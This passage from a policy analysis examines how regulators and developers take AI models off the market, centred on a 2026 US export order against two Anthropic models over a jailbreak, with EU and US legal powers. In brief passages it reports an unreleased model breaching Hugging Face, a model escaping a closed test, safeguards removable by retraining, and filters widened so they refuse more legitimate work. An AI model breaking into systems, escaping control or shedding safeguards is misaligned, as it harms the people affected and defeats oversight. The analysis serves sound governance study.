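The government seems to have settled for less than it first wanted. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were insisting on safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts think is impossible for any current model. What they got was a filter aimed at one technique, plus a set of promises about how Anthropic would behave in future. The company undertook to:

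- give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards;
- report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly;
- provide staff and computing power for joint security research;
- help write a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. If officials and Anthropic had shared such a scale in June, they would at least have been judging jailbreaks by the same criteria.

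*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick lifted the controls on the strength of Anthropic's commitments, which extend to its release of future models. He reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The specific terms are secret, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, so outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic is keeping to them or how close a second order might be.

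### Security experts and allies object

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the order. More than 40 people had signed by the evening of Sunday 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 had signed by Tuesday. The signatories included executives at Sophos, Zoom and Adobe and researchers at Google and Nvidia.

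The signatories argued that the jailbreak only let people review code for flaws, which defenders do every day. They wrote that other models could do the same, so the order took a good tool from defenders and barely inconvenienced attackers. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and signed the letter, had read Amazon's report, which Anthropic shared with her. She told Axios that the government's response was far out of line with the report's contents.

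Her view carries weight because few outsiders had seen the report, although Anthropic chose to show it to her. Some security specialists criticized the letter. Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security start-up Embroidery, said that its claims contradicted each other and that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway. Davi Ottenheimer, who opposed the order, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier described as a threat (SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*). The controls stayed in force for more than two weeks after the letter appeared, so it is hard to credit the letter with ending them.

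The order cut off users in other countries, whose governments had no part in the decision. Most of the recorded foreign criticism came from individual politicians. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. At the G7 summit that week, allied leaders called for cooperation on safety standards, and Amodei urged the governments there not to "splinter" in how they regulate AI.

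Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* contrasts the order with a presidential memorandum issued a week earlier, which insisted that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend. The order made Anthropic do much the same to US allies. Such criticism does not appear to have shortened the shutdown, but it gives other governments a reason to prefer models that Washington cannot switch off.

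### How Anthropic handled the order

Anthropic complied with the order but criticised it in the statement announcing the withdrawal. It called the order disproportionate to a narrow flaw and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt" new releases. It also apologised to customers and described the episode as a misunderstanding. Drug companies have similarly withdrawn products while rejecting the FDA's reasoning.

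Anthropic is not known to have challenged the order in court. The lawsuit came from Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company and Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, which asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Customers have more reason to sue than it first appears, because they lose the product and have no part in the negotiations.

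Anthropic sued the government in another 2026 dispute, so a general reluctance to sue does not explain its restraint here. After the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk in February and March 2026. They also told federal agencies to stop using its products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued, and in August a federal judge ruled for the company, calling the evidence behind the measures "slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). A second, narrower case was still pending in late August (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026).

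Several differences probably explain why Anthropic litigated its dispute with the Pentagon but negotiated over the Commerce order. The Pentagon's measures were meant to be permanent, and ending them would have meant giving up a principle. Commerce officials told Anthropic they would lift their order once it had dealt with their security concerns, and a lawsuit could easily have taken longer than resolving those concerns. Anthropic had also filed confidentially to go public, and Bove argues that an open fight with the administration could have hurt the listing.

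Refusing to obey would also have been hard to explain given Anthropic's public positions. On 10 June, two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing of advanced models. Even in its protest, Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law.

Sarepta is the closest match among the drug cases. For three days it refused the FDA's request to stop shipping Elevidys. Both companies refused for as long as doing so was lawful and did them little harm, then concentrated on getting the product back on the market.

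The same government made two requests of Anthropic within a few weeks. Anthropic promptly dropped a Korean telecoms company as a customer, but it would not withdraw its newest product on a few hours' notice. This fits the earlier AI cases, in which developers gave way quickly when the concession was small.

### How much to infer from one episode

The safest inference, though it rests on only two cases, is that a large Western developer will very probably obey this kind of order within a day or so. The June 2026 order took effect at once and carried criminal penalties, and Anthropic shut down its hosted models the same evening, although it disagreed with every part of the reasoning. OpenAI took a day to obey Italy's interim order in 2023.

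The request's failure is weaker evidence of how developers are likely to respond. Anthropic had little information and at most a few hours to decide, whereas Eisai and Pfizer had private talks with the FDA before any announcement. With a week and a written report, Anthropic might have agreed to suspend Fable 5. Its earlier dispute with the Pentagon could also have affected both sides. Sacks and other officials denied any link between that dispute and the order, but one administration official told Axios that some colleagues had regarded Anthropic as a bad actor all along. A developer on better terms with the White House might have been shown more patience or agreed more quickly.

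Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have built much on it, and its customers could go back to Opus 4.8. Withdrawing a model that thousands of companies had relied on for a year would cost far more and give the developer a stronger motive to go to court. The developer might win, since lawyers dispute whether export control law covers access to a hosted model. Commerce ended the controls before any known ruling on that question, so the next developer could still raise it.

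A developer asked to withdraw a model now will know what happened to Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners because the administration had asked it to, an arrangement it described as a short-term step. OpenAI had received no order, but it had seen its rival's models go offline two weeks earlier. Holding back a new model does a developer less harm than withdrawing one already on sale, though. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that companies now know about the "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate before release, S&P Global (2026) reported. A request from Washington is more likely to succeed now than it was on the afternoon of 12 June, at least until a court rules that Commerce lacks the power to issue such orders.

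Regulators outside the United States can't assume they would get the same response. Anthropic is based in the United States and plans to list its shares there, so it could not respond to the order by leaving the market, as DeepSeek did in Italy. An American company might respond just as quickly to a European order, but it could comply by blocking European users and leaving the model unchanged for everyone else.

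## How a model is taken out of use, and how that differs from a drug or a car

Anthropic took two hosted models offline in under five hours in June 2026. No drug company or carmaker could remove a product from the market that quickly. Open-weight models, however, are harder to remove than any drug. The speed of removal affects which responses a company can defend, as do quick software fixes, rivals with the same flaw, and customers who have built products on a model.

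### Switching off a hosted model

To withdraw a model, a developer has to close every route by which users reach it. It removes the model from the menu in its own app and blocks it in its programming interface, or API, through which other companies' software sends requests. An API request for a retired Claude model returns a "404" error, the code a browser shows for a missing web page.

Amazon and Google sell Claude through their own cloud services and set their own retirement dates there, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. A forecaster measuring time to removal should therefore count to the day the last reseller stops offering the model.

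Customers' products that call a model fail as soon as its API is shut off. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig suggested in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies look for internal tools, sales platforms and code-management systems that called either model. Customers also lose any versions they have trained further on their own data. OpenAI, for example, disables these when it retires the base model.

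Finally, the developer points users to another model, usually an older one in an emergency. In a planned retirement, users have time to test the replacement. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets notice periods of six months for most models, three for specialised versions and as little as two weeks for previews, "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". Customers had no notice in June, and the reviewer in ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* had to stop a programming project because the older Opus models were much less accurate at it.

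Retiring a model doesn't always end its use. Anthropic keeps the weights of retired models and still offers Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026, to paying subscribers and approved API users. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. A regulator that wants all use to stop has to ask for that explicitly.

### Partial measures and what they leave in place

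| Measure | What the developer does | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Blocks dangerous requests or answers | The ability itself, for anyone who gets past the filter |
| Limit by user | Serves only approved customers | Full ability for them, and for anyone who breaks into their accounts |
| Limit by country | Blocks connections that appear to come from there | The model everywhere else, and for local users who disguise their location |
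| Limit by task | Bans a use, or disables a feature such as web browsing | Every other use; a ban also depends on the developer noticing breaches |
| Rate limit | Caps how many requests each user can send | Every ability, at a smaller scale |
| Rerouting | Sends sensitive conversations to another model | The original model for all other conversations |
| Rollback | Replaces an update with the previous version | Any flaw that the previous version shares |

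Users may not notice some of these changes. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

Moving people to an older model can also leave the original problem in place. Opus 4.8 handles the requests that Fable 5's new filter blocks, but it could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5 when Anthropic repeated Amazon's test. The switch therefore does little about the behaviour that started the dispute, though it protects against anything else Fable 5 might do, which was the NSA's larger worry.

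None of these measures stops the developer from using the model internally, and neither does withdrawal. The June order was unusual because it barred Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its foreign customers. Internal use matters because some of the worst incidents have involved models that were never on sale. Withdrawing all of OpenAI's products would not have prevented the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, because an unreleased OpenAI model carried it out, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

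### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says open-weight models have "no undo button". Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy and share them indefinitely, whereas withdrawn pills eventually run out or expire.

Modified versions make a published model harder to withdraw. People retrain models, compress them to run on smaller machines and upload the results under new names. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and its users were increasingly publishing modified versions, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on an ordinary computer, where no cloud company can monitor them. Retraining can also remove safeguards, and Gomes cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that this takes minutes and a few dozen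 training examples.

The developer's licence is a weak substitute for control. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that the Chinese military had used Meta's models even though Meta's licence prohibited it.

A regulator can still make a model harder to get by going to other companies.

| Target | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The official download and new versions | Existing copies |
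| Hosting sites such as Hugging Face | The best-known copies and modified versions | Mirrors elsewhere, and versions under unfamiliar names |
| App stores | Phone apps built on the model | Websites and programs that people install themselves |
| Commercial hosts and cloud providers | Paid access to the model | Private servers and personal computers |
| Businesses that build on the model | Products sold under their names | Private use |

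Commercial hosts matter most for withdrawing the largest models, which need expensive servers that few people own. A small model that runs on a laptop is practically impossible to withdraw once people have downloaded it.

Gomes argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards tools that nobody monitors. He cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected, or had evidence, that employees used AI tools their organisation had banned. The survey concerned workplace rules about public chatbots, so it is only indirect evidence about withdrawn models, but it is a reason to expect a fair amount of use to continue after a withdrawal.

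An open-weight developer is probably more likely than a drug company to agree to a withdrawal, because it loses little by deleting a download when others already supply the model. The withdrawal would also achieve much less. No regulator in the disputes covered so far asked a developer to take down published weights, so this prediction is untested. A developer whose business depends on a reputation for openness might well refuse and argue that removal would be pointless.

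### How the developer's choice differs from a drug company's

Endo withdrew Opana ER gradually so that patients could see their doctors, and the phenformin order allowed 90 days to end general sales. An AI developer has no stock to collect, so if it asks for weeks to withdraw a model, the delay is for its customers' benefit or its own. This makes a developer more likely than a drug company to agree, particularly to a temporary suspension, since it can restore the model as soon as the dispute ends. But a developer that might otherwise have stalled has to refuse openly or go to court. Its remaining argument for delay is that it promised customers notice, and OpenAI's promise already includes an exception for safety and compliance.

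Because a developer can change a deployed model quickly, it is less likely than a drug maker to withdraw its product fully and much more likely to offer a partial fix. Endo could not change the tablets it had already sold, whereas Anthropic had a new filter ready in less than three weeks and Tesla changed the software in two million cars without a visit to a dealer. Anthropic can also offer to adjust its filters at once. It sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets past them usually reaches only low-risk material. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and had already widened it for Fable 5. A developer under pressure can widen the margin again, but its model will then refuse more legitimate work. Regulators will find it hard to insist on a complete fix, as US officials seem to have found with Fable 5.

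Companies will also complain that the regulator has singled them out. Drugs can share a danger too, but comparing them takes long trials, whereas an AI developer can type the same prompts into a rival's model. On the evening of the June order, Anthropic was already arguing that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do what the government objected to. A developer is less likely to agree to a withdrawal when it would lose customers to a rival whose product has the same flaw.

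The effect should be smaller if the regulator approaches all the leading developers together. By one account, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all paused their cryptography research after the NSA's request, though a developer gives up less by pausing research than by withdrawing a product.

Developers also become less likely to agree to withdraw a model as more business customers depend on it, because each customer has a reason to complain, seek compensation or move to a competitor. A drug company's customers can usually switch prescriptions, but a company that has built software on a model has to rewrite and retest that software. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, as saying that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. They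 lost that work although they had done nothing wrong.

Models have short commercial lives, however, which helps the regulator. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 between 12 and 14 months after the dates in their version names. A drug company can lose many years of sales when it withdraws a product, but a developer asked to withdraw a year-old model may only have to bring forward a retirement it had already planned. Hoechst Marion Roussel similarly gave up Seldane once it had a replacement. The hardest model to withdraw is probably one that has been out for several months, has many businesses relying on it and has no successor yet.

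### GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

Some users become attached to a particular model. The clearest case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT, restored and then removed again, with no regulator involved. Wu gives the dates of the launch and both removals. Willison (2025) reproduces the post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first agreed to restore it, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* covers the full return. The other dates come from OpenAI's notices, including *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

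| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI launches GPT-5 and removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| 8 August 2025 | Altman says subscribers to the Plus plan can keep using GPT-4o |
| Mid-August 2025 | GPT-4o returns for all paying users; Altman promises "plenty of notice" before any future removal |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces the retirement |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT but stays in the API |
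| 3 April 2026 | GPT-4o leaves the custom chatbots that business customers had built in ChatGPT |
| 23 October 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of the original GPT-4o version in the API |

A campaign had formed around the hashtag #keep4o. Wu analysed 61,846 posts that used it and found that people defended both the relationship they had built with the model and their right to a say in its replacement. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) traces the opposition to some users having built their work around GPT-4o and others seeing it as a companion and grieving for it. Being denied a choice turned private complaints into organised protest. Both studies looked at people who had joined the campaign, so they can't show how many ChatGPT users felt this way.

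By the second removal, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to OpenAI (2026), though with hundreds of millions of users that could still be several hundred thousand people. OpenAI had also made newer models warmer and easier to customise in response to the complaints. It removed GPT-4o the second time with 15 days' notice, 190 days after the first removal.

Users' attachment to a model makes its developer somewhat less likely than a drug company to agree to a withdrawal, and more likely to ask for time. Patients campaigned to keep Avastin, but they appealed to the FDA, which didn't depend on their money. ChatGPT users can cancel their subscriptions, and OpenAI gave way within a day when they protested the removal of GPT-4o. A request from a regulator would let the company blame the regulator. But the regulator may be making the request because of the attachment itself,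 since OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. In that case, the regulator should expect the loudest protests from the users it most wants to protect.

### What developers have promised in writing

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) proposes a process for restricting dangerous models or taking them down. Developers would decide in advance what triggers a restriction or shutdown and who can order it. They would then monitor their models, act when a trigger is met, and review the incident before restoring service. The paper also recommends arranging substitutes for customers in safety-critical work and signing contracts that let developers cut off access. The most extreme measures it considers are destroying a model and barring its return until an independent review approves it.

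Developers have since adopted measures that resemble some of the study's proposals, such as OpenAI's exception for urgent retirements and Anthropic's automatic switch to Opus 4.8. However, the main published policies lack a clear trigger for withdrawing a model already on sale.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. For models already in use, OpenAI has an incident plan. A regulator's warning can start the plan, and response teams then investigate and, if necessary, "mitigate and contain" the incident. The passages on mitigation and incidents contain no promise to withdraw the model. The closest thing to a trigger for withdrawal is OpenAI's internal record of why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might stop holding. A regulator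 could ask to see those conditions and whether they have been met.

Anthropic has weakened its promises. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. Some further commitments apply only when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. For models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, the company's own plans consist of measures such as filters, access controls and testing.

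Published safety commitments are useful because critics and regulators can quote them, but companies can rewrite them when they become burdensome. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered such commitments worthless. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

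After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to begin deploying mitigations immediately if it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers were using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. It did not mention withdrawing the model, even in that case. These policies are good evidence that a developer will offer safeguards, but very little evidence that it will agree to take a model down.

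## Legal powers that can take a model off the market today

The EU AI Act lists withdrawal and recall of a general-purpose model among the regulator's powers. The United States has no comparable general statute, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law instead. Other governments can use rules on personal data, illegal content or registration to stop a chatbot. No court is known to have decided whether any of these powers can force a developer to withdraw a model, so much of what follows is based on the wording of the laws.

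| Power | Who holds it | What it allows | How fast | Cost of ignoring it | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | A request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No fixed deadline | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | EU courts |
| EU interim measure | European Commission | An order keeping a model off the EU market | On the date in the decision | Unclear | EU courts |
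| EU AI Act, Articles 75 to 75c | AI Office | An order to fix, withdraw or recall a product built on the developer's own model | After preliminary findings | Fines, plus daily payments | EU courts |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | National authorities | An order to fix, withdraw or recall other AI products | At most 15 working days after the finding | National ban and fines | National courts |
| US "is informed" letter | Commerce Department | A licence requirement for supplying foreign nationals | Immediately | Criminal and civil penalties | Federal courts, on narrow grounds |
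| US consumer protection law | Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general | A court injunction | Weeks for a preliminary one, often years for a full case | Contempt of court | Higher courts |
| GDPR | Data protection authorities | A ban on processing personal data | Immediately | Fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million | National courts |
| China's generative AI rules | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries | An order to suspend a service | Immediately | Blocking, and penalties under several laws | Administrative review or lawsuit |

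### The EU's powers over models

The European Commission can start by demanding documents under Article 91 of the EU AI Act. If the documents don't settle whether a developer is complying, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers that the most capable models pose, for instance to public security. *Article 92* allows it to use outside experts and request access to the source code.

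*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026 to set out the detailed procedure, extends that access to the model's weights and to anything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off its logs so that the company cannot see how officials are testing the model.

Article 93 then lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can ask for risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, but the text requires only that a withdrawal request be "necessary and appropriate". A developer would argue that lawmakers can't have meant the more drastic step to need less evidence, and the EU's general principle of proportionality would support that argument.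 The Commission will probably test a model before asking for its withdrawal anyway, because it would need the results in court.

The AI Office can choose whether to hold a structured dialogue before making a request, so a developer can't count on the chance to settle by offering binding commitments. If the developer does settle, its commitments also count in its favour when the Commission sets any later fine.

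Even after a settlement, the Commission can reopen closed proceedings under the July regulation if the developer breaks its commitments, if the decision relied on misleading information, or if the risks change significantly. A model's risks can change quickly as users find new ways to exploit it, so a developer that settles over one jailbreak may face reopened proceedings over another.

### What declining an Article 93 request costs

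Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that declines an Article 93 request up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The fine depends on how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. The same ceiling applies to a developer that withholds documents or blocks an evaluation, although Christoph puts the ceiling for those infringements at 1%.

For some developers, the maximum fine would be less than the revenue at stake. If a company earned a tenth of its worldwide revenue by selling the model in the EU, a fine of 3% of worldwide revenue would equal about 110 days of those sales. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment", a sum that grows every day until a company obeys, but it only empowers the Commission to impose fines. A developer that keeps selling would therefore face a capped penalty, though the Commission might try to fine it again.

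The fine would also take a long time. The developer gets at least 21 days to reply in writing to the Commission's preliminary findings and can ask to see the evidence in the file. The Digital Services Act is the best guide to the rest of the timetable. The Commission opened proceedings against X under that law in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025, under rules that allow up to 6% of turnover. Christoph notes that none of the law's early cases produced a fine in the first year. Christoph adds that the AI Office's unit for the most advanced models is small and has few qualified outside evaluators to draw on, so its first case is unlikely to go faster.

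The EU's Court of Justice can review any Commission decision under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, which reproduces the Act's explanatory text. It is less clear whether a developer could challenge a withdrawal request itself or would have to wait for a fine. EU courts review acts with binding legal effects, and a request backed by a fine probably has them. Suing doesn't suspend a decision, so a developer would have to ask the court separately for a stay, as Advanz did over Ocaliva.

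### Interim measures, and whether the Commission can order them

Article 5(3) of the July regulation could let the Commission act much faster. It lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market", before it opens any proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie (at first sight) finding that the developer has broken the Act. The 21-day minimum doesn't help the developer here, because it covers only replies to preliminary findings.

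The technology trade association CCIA Europe objected to the interim measures while the regulation was still a draft. Its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) argued that the AI Act and the EU's product inspection law allow such measures only against AI systems, not models, and that an implementing regulation can't add powers missing from the law it implements. It also pointed out that the draft gave developers no right to be heard, and that halting a model could break many products built on it and might be technically impossible for open-source models. The association wanted the provision deleted, or at least limited to a "direct and immediate" risk. The Commission kept the interim measures but lengthened the minimum period for replying to preliminary findings from 14 days to 21.

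The objection is serious. The Commission based its regulation on two articles that let it set out the details of evaluations and of proceedings that may end in a fine. Neither article mentions stopping sales, and an order issued before proceedings open is hard to describe as a detail of those proceedings.

The Commission's best precedent for ordering interim measures is probably *Camera Care* (1980), a competition case. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could order such measures against a company even though the competition rules of the time did not mention them. The court also required the Commission to respect the company's procedural rights, including a hearing. If judges followed that case, they could accept the power in principle and still annul an order that the Commission had issued without hearing the developer.

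Another gap is that Article 101 does not list defying an interim measure among the things the Commission can fine. If a developer ignored one, the Commission would probably have to fine it for the underlying infringement, or make a request under Article 93 and fine it for refusing. Large developers' lawyers will have noticed this gap, but few of these companies would want to test it.

### AI products, and the role of national authorities

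The EU can act more forcefully against a chatbot than against the model inside it. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, put the AI Office in charge of products whose developer also made the underlying model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Commission's *Article 75* lists the exceptions, such as AI in critical infrastructure and most AI that police forces or banks supply. The new powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. They should cover ordinary uses of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

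The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, gives the AI Office the powers of a product inspector under *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), which include ordering a product's withdrawal or recall. The AI Office must send preliminary findings before it formally rules that a product breaks the Act. It can then order the company to comply by a set date and charge up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day it doesn't. At the full 5% of turnover, the total would exceed a fine of 3% of annual turnover after 219 days.

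The AI Office can use this power only if it finds a breach of a rule that applies to AI products. The rules for high-risk products, such as software that screens job applicants, start only in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. The power is therefore hard to use against a chatbot that helps people hack, and the Commission would have to rely on its weaker powers over the model.

Regulators can act more easily against sexualised images. Since 2 December 2026 the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies if that is the system's purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards. Fines for banned practices go up to 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*. If Grok produced such images in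 the EU again, the AI Office could order X to stop them or withdraw the tool, and impose daily penalties until it complied.

National authorities supervise most other AI products, such as a recruitment tool that a start-up has built on someone else's model. European Commission's *Article 79* sets out their procedure:

1. The authority evaluates a product that it has reason to think endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.
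2. If the product breaks the Act, the authority tells the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.
3. If the company doesn't, the authority bans or restricts the product in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
4. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other countries must take suitable measures too. For banned practices the period is 30 days.

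This looks quick on paper, but governments have been slow to set it up. They had until August 2025 to name their authorities and a single point of contact. By March 2026 the Commission's list had contacts for eight of the 27 countries, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026). Even a successful national withdrawal would remove only one customer's product, and the model would stay on sale to everyone else.

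### Models that have never been on sale

Several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened while developers were testing models internally, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers them. The Commission told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that developers of advanced models must control systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until they retire the model. On that view, the duty applies even if the model wasn't on sale when it broke into someone's systems.

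Gianmarco Gori, a law researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company places a product on the market. Article 2(8) supports that reading, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model's release. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but lawmakers wrote that phrase for planned trials. A developer whose model escaped from a closed test would say it never meant to run a real-world trial.

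Much of this disagreement disappears when the measures in Article 93 are considered separately. A company can't withdraw a model it has never supplied, so the withdrawal part of the article seems useless against an internal model. The Commission could still ask the developer to comply with its duty to assess and reduce risks, if that duty applies before release. Brando Benifei, who negotiated the Act for the European Parliament, also spoke of restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market".

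Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin regards market restriction as one of the Act's strongest tools but expects developers to get round it by saying they have fixed the problem or moved to a different model. He suggests that regulators say which measures they could require instead, such as cutting a model's internet access until the developer has made it safe.

### The American export control letter

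The Commerce Department can send "is informed" letters under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it. Commerce doesn't have to publish the letters, and it has sent them fairly often to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about specific buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls that use of the law unprecedented.

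Wilful violations carry fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties can reach several hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the transaction for each violation. Suing is difficult because Congress exempted export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge a federal agency. A company would have to show that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority or violated the Constitution.

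The letter cited two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. One is a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China. The other lets the government place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The first does not fit well with an order that also barred Canadians and Britons, and the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve.

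### Is using a model remotely an "export"?

Giving a foreigner in the United States access to a model is a deemed export only if it amounts to a "release" of controlled technology or source code. The dispute is about whether a chatbot's answer releases the technology behind it.

The argument that export controls don't cover remote use of a model rests mostly on the text of the rules. Someone who sends Fable 5 a prompt gets back text and never sees the weights, the design or the code. The Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Harvard Law Review draws a comparison with ordinary software, where the deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but not the compiled version that computers run, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from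 the compiled version to the source. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote use, so Congress seems to have doubted that the law already covered it.

Commerce has two main replies. The first is that a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this, which makes it awkward for the company to argue that access transfers nothing. The second is that the answers themselves may be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks that could cover a model's output if it helps someone build tools for a cyberattack. But the June letter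 controlled the models as a whole and did not single out dangerous answers.

The critics have the stronger argument about ordinary users. The government has a much stronger case on weights, because they are the technology itself. An order limited to weights would not affect customers, but it would affect the developer's foreign employees. Rozenshtein notes that these might include the researchers the developer needs to fix the problem.

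Commerce could hardly use a letter of this kind to withdraw an open-weight model after its release, because the regulations exempt software that has been widely disseminated. The Harvard Law Review suggests Anthropic might have used that exemption, but it fits a model that anyone can download far better than one that runs on a company's servers.

Commerce has also not published a test for deciding which models to control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two possible approaches. The government could control a model only if it lets an adversary do something that other available models don't, which would keep such orders rare. Or it could control any model with a sensitive ability, whatever else is on the market, which would cover nearly every leading model. Hoefer acknowledges an advantage of the second approach, since a government that waits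 for proof may act after an ability has spread. The second approach is also easier to administer, which makes it the more likely default. Anthropic's argument that rivals' models can do the same thing is a good defence under the first approach but would be irrelevant under the second.

The government has a better-established tool for models from foreign developers. A 2019 executive order and the rules under it let Commerce ban technology from companies tied to foreign adversaries. In June 2024 Commerce used them to ban Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, from making new sales after 30 days and providing software updates after about 100. It could ban a Chinese chatbot the same way, though downloaded copies of its weights would still be hard to reach.

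### Consumer protection and state law

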